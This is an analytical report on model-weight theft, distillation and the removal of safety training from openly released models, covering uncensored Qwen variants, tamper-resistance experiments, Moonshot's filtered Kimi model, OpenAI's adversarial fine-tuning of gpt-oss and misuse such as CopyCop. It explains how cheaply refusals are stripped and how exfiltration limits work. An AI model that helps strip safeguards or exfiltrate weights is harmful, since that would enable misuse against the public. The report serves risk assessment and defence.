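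How many of the teacher's refusals carry over to the student probably depends on what the developer asks the teacher. The agencies say the Chinese companies wanted skills such as programming, mathematics, legal work and customer service. Requests of this kind, like Alpaca's everyday tasks, seldom lead to a refusal. If the teacher refused one request in 1,000, a million exchanges would contain 1,000 refusals, and the developer might well delete those because they don't help teach programming. The student could then learn to program like the teacher but not which programming requests to refuse.

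Testing a finished commercial model can't settle the question, because its developer may have added its own safety training. A better experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with the teacher's answers and the other with human-written answers. Any difference in how often the two refuse harmful requests would then come from the teacher's answers.

### The public record on stolen weights

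Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights up to December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents above is one either. Axios notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can be designs or software, so the charge alone doesn't mean that the engineer took any weights.

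Stealing the weights of a leading model is harder than borrowing an account. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and that only approved devices can connect to the systems that hold them. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Its weights take up several terabytes. If a model took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying it out would take

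2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds

or about 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic hasn't published its actual limit. Such a limit does nothing against distillation, because a billion tokens of English text come to only about 4 GB, and they leave as ordinary answers to customers.

Anthropic designed these protections to stop most criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It says it cannot currently defend against state attackers with advanced methods, or against insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. RAND had reached a similar view of state attackers in 2024.

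A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, whereas NovelAI's and LLaMA's weights became public knowledge because people shared them. Let p be the chance that a theft has happened, judged before looking at the record, and d the chance that the public would have heard about it. If the public record contains no theft, the chance falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20%, to take an illustrative figure, and the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, the lack of a public record lowers the chance of a theft to about 2%. If the public would hear of only two in ten, the chance is still about 17%. The lack of a record is therefore good evidence that no leading model's weights are circulating openly, but weak evidence that no government has a copy.

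David Lindner, the security chief who thought unauthorized use of Mythos was inevitable, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already done so too. That is a guess about access to the model, which is much easier to get than the weights. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it out of the public record, since a theft without known victims isn't a critical safety incident under California's SB 53.

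## Safety-trained models released openly: the nearest evidence on what a leak would do

The best-known leaked models provide little evidence about what happens to safety training after a leak. LLaMA and the leaked version of Llama 3.1 405B were base models, which aren't trained to refuse requests. NovelAI's full image model seems to have had no trained limits, and nobody has measured how often miqu refused before people altered it. Better evidence comes from models that developers trained to refuse harmful requests and then deliberately published.

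Evidence from open releases probably overstates how fast altered versions of a leaked model would appear and how widely people would use them. A published model comes with documentation, software that runs it properly from the first day, and a licence that lets companies build on it. A leaked model may have none of these, and few companies would openly base a product on stolen weights.

Evidence from openly released models may understate the harm a leak would do. A company that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to filter its training data or test an altered copy of its model, and that model may well be more capable than any open one.

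### Qwen 3.8

The Chinese company Alibaba published two of its Qwen 3.8 language models in August 2026. The larger, with 2.4 trillion parameters, came out on August 12. According to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), Alibaba had never before published the weights of a model in its top commercial class. Even at 4 bits per weight, the larger model takes up 1.2 terabytes, so hardly anyone could run it at home.

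The smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, followed on August 14. Like WizardLM-2, it has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Willison ran a 17 GB compressed copy on a laptop (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, 2026).

Versions without refusals were spreading within six days of that second release. On August 20, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* ("It will do everything you ask"), an article for the French site Numerama, that "uncensored" versions had multiplied soon after Qwen 3.8 came out. Numerama tested some of them. In 2023, versions of LLaMA without refusals took about ten weeks to appear, though hobbyists first had to wait for someone to turn LLaMA into a chatbot.

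Another French journalist had a similar experience that autumn with an uncensored model running on a local computer. *Test d'une IA non censurée* (Golberg, 2026) reports that the model complied confidently with dangerous requests. Tests like these show that a model will comply, but they are much weaker evidence that its answers would work, because a model can be confidently wrong about chemistry or malware, and a journalist can't safely try the instructions.

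The most precise figures for Qwen 3.8 concern political censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) explains that Qwen models avoid many questions that are sensitive in China, and that on October 31 a company called Interpretic AI released a version of the 27-billion-parameter model with this censorship removed. The report's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), gives the results for 113 sensitive questions asked in Chinese. The original model censored 98 of its answers (86.7%), and the altered model censored 4 (3.5%).

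Interpretic used another language model as the judge and didn't say which one, or whether a person checked its decisions. The company also has an interest in showing that its version works. Still, only a very unreliable judge would turn a small change into a fall from 98 to 4. Political censorship and safety refusals both come from training a model to refuse requests, so a similar drop in safety refusals seems likely, although Interpretic did not measure it.

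A second company, Hirundo, altered an older Qwen model that writes software. On Hirundo's own 500 questions, the share of censored, slanted or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. On ten programming tasks, the altered model produced working applications about as often as the original, so it lost little of its ability.

These examples also show that plenty of people want an altered model for legitimate uses, such as getting straight answers about Chinese history.

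The hosted version of a Qwen model may have an extra safeguard that would not come with the weights. In May 2025 the testing project SpeechMap got many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and took them as a sign of an additional filter on the company's servers.

### Counting the altered models

No reliable count of altered Qwen 3.8 models appears to exist, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted altered language models in general in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They found 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on a large model-sharing website. The number of new altered models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The website had labelled only 16.5% of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences.

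The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which makes a total of

11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million

The number of users must be far smaller than the number of downloads, because one person can download many models and automated systems may download the same one repeatedly. The average of 15,461 downloads per altered model is also misleading. Each of the ten most popular models had over 2.5 million downloads, together at least 14% of the total, so a typical altered model had far fewer than the average.

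*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted more strictly, separating newly altered models from repackaged copies. It found 3,471 newly altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them between January 2024 and early March 2026. An average of about 89 new models appeared each month until November 2025, when a free program automated the work, and about 338 a month after that.

These figures allow a rough estimate for Qwen. Chinese models made up 43% to 51% of recent uploads in the study, and Qwen models made up 80% of the Chinese ones over the whole period. Taking 47% as the middle of the range gives

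338 × 0.47 × 0.80 ≈ 127

newly altered Qwen models a month, of all generations. If that pace held until August, Qwen 3.8 would have met a large group of people who already knew what to do with it. 10a Labs thinks they choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese.

Copying makes altered models hard to remove. More than a thousand accounts had published at least one newly altered model, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. A website could slow the spread by acting against a few accounts, though it couldn't remove copies stored elsewhere. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says copies of its models survive.

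Most of this activity involves small models, because they can run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the total. A leaked model with a trillion parameters would probably attract fewer hobbyists, but one well-equipped person could alter it and share the result.

The totals are uncertain. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the candidates once, with no human check, and covered only one model-sharing website. The difference between 872 new models in one month and an average of 89 is at least partly because the teams counted different things.

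Altered models still refuse some unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who examined 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some alterations are evidently crude, but others remove almost all refusals. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model that reportedly refused only 2.2% of the time.

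Research since 2023 has consistently found that safety training is cheap to undo. For a small model, the computing costs under $10 if a GPU rents for $4 an hour. That estimate is based on *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports that even protections designed to resist tampering fail within several hundred steps of further training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

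Undoing refusals takes little effort because the model still has the knowledge it was trained not to share. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the full collection of text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

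The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, which cleared more than 90% of the collection with little computing. In the strict version, the team discarded the rest, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored almost half of them. This review took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

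The standard test can overstate what a model has learned. It has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore made two stricter tests. The first kept only 868 questions whose answers three other models could not guess from the options alone. In the second, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

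The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense, so the filter had removed the dangerous biology knowledge without noticeably harming their other abilities.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, in about 10,000 steps. Each attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. At $4 an hour, that comes to

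17 × 2 × 4 = $136

The filtered models' protection was still working at the end, and had lasted more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles also soon stopped the added defences from working, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. A hobbyist who retrains a model only to improve its storytelling could therefore weaken an added defence by accident.

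O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run many more. They think getting the text is harder. The team that made the biology collection reported spending over $200,000 on it, its tests and similar material for other fields. Truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That might stop a lone amateur, but a government laboratory could easily pay for it.

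The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When the researchers included the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web might find the missing information itself, although the researchers point out that a person could run the same search. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, made supplied information harder to use. No combination of defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

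Filtering also seems to work badly against some kinds of harm. Two other teams removed toxic text from the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. If so, filtering would have done little to prevent the hateful and sexual chatbots that people built on LLaMA. It is useful mainly for preventing rarer and potentially much worse misuse.

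The models in the experiment were also small, weak for their size and never trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to a leading model that can infer missing information from what it learned in training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach to limit the hacking skills of a far larger model. Constantin (2026) reported on October 23, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that its open release would not push the limits of freely available models. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

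Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not intended to train the model to exploit software flaws, but noticed that its ability to do so kept rising as training continued. The company traced this to security material mixed in with the programming data. It removed that material from the later stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Because the new model builds on an earlier one, Kimi K3, the filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

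To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. In Moonshot's test, a model gets the code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
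| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Maier calls the resulting 81% success rate high for a model meant for public download, and the table supports this. An attacker who found the released model slightly too weak could use DeepSeek's instead.

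This result is much weaker than the one for biology, probably partly because a model can program well without knowing any virology, whereas finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer therefore can't remove all of that skill and still have a model that programs well. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much of the lost 9.5 points further training would restore.

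K3's low score may have a different cause. In July, the British and US government institutes that test AI examined K3's hacking abilities before its weights were due (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and suggested that distillation might be the reason. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as the White House alleges, the training data would have included few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Anthropic's blocking would, in effect, have filtered Moonshot's training data. Any such effect didn't last, since Moonshot's next model scored 81% three months later.

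### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI tested altered copies of the larger gpt-oss model before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another to solve hacking challenges, which require breaking into a practice system.

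Both versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a hosted service and rated below its "High" level of danger. gpt-oss may have added a little ability in biology beyond what other open models had, but OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests. These results contributed to the company's decision to publish gpt-oss.

OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so its failure to reach the "High" level in this test is good evidence that an amateur would have failed too, at least in 2025. The test also covers the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models, because the biology version could search the web.

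The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because OpenAI's filters and account bans apply to o3 but not to a private copy of gpt-oss. A slightly weaker model without those controls could be more useful to a criminal. Moonshot's argument for releasing K3.1 Pro has the same problem, because it rests partly on the model being less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

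Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is a fairer measure of what its release added. But the result depends on when the comparison is made, and each developer can release a slightly more capable model than the last and still seem to add little. For a leak, the result would depend on how far the leaked model was ahead of the open ones. gpt-oss added little because similar models were already free to download. The same test on a company's best private model could give a very different result, and after a leak it would be too late to act on it.

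### Recorded misuse

The clearest case of an influence operation running its own altered models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that the network was running uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, on its own machines. CopyCop had set up more than 300 websites that year, some posing as local news outlets or fact-checkers.

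Recorded Future considered it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer living in Moscow, ran the websites with support from Russian military intelligence. The evidence about who ran the websites is fairly strong because researchers had followed the network since 2024. There is weaker evidence about which model they used, because outsiders can't inspect the network's machines and have to rely on Recorded Future's analysis.

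The altered models probably made a modest difference. The network appears to have used OpenAI's hosted models earlier, so it could produce propaganda without Llama. Running its own copies let it avoid refusals and the risk that a provider would notice and close its accounts. It is unknown how many readers the articles persuaded.

Evidence of criminal use is plentiful but mostly indirect. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Nine were dedicated malware generators, and at least one imitated WormGPT, a 2023 phishing chatbot. The other 1,232 projects could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes. Many were general chatbots, and a company might use some of the security tools to test its own defences.

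A published tool is evidence of what its maker intended, but not of whether it harmed anyone. Some of these projects may never have had a user other than their author. Others may have done serious damage that investigators could not trace to a particular model, because malware seldom contains any sign of what wrote it.

New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began months before the release of the program that automated the removal of refusals, and 10a Labs links it to the spread of ready-to-run copies. Few people would therefore probably use a leaked model until someone had packaged it for ordinary computers. miqu was already compressed when it leaked, and for LLaMA that step took about a week.

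There is better evidence about the models involved in two other kinds of misuse. ChatBIT's developers named LLaMA as their base model in their own paper, and offenders have made abusive images with openly released image models. Neither case required anyone to first overcome a language model's refusals. CopyCop is closer to what a leak of a safety-trained model might lead to, though its operators did not need a leak because Meta had published Llama 3 for anyone to download.
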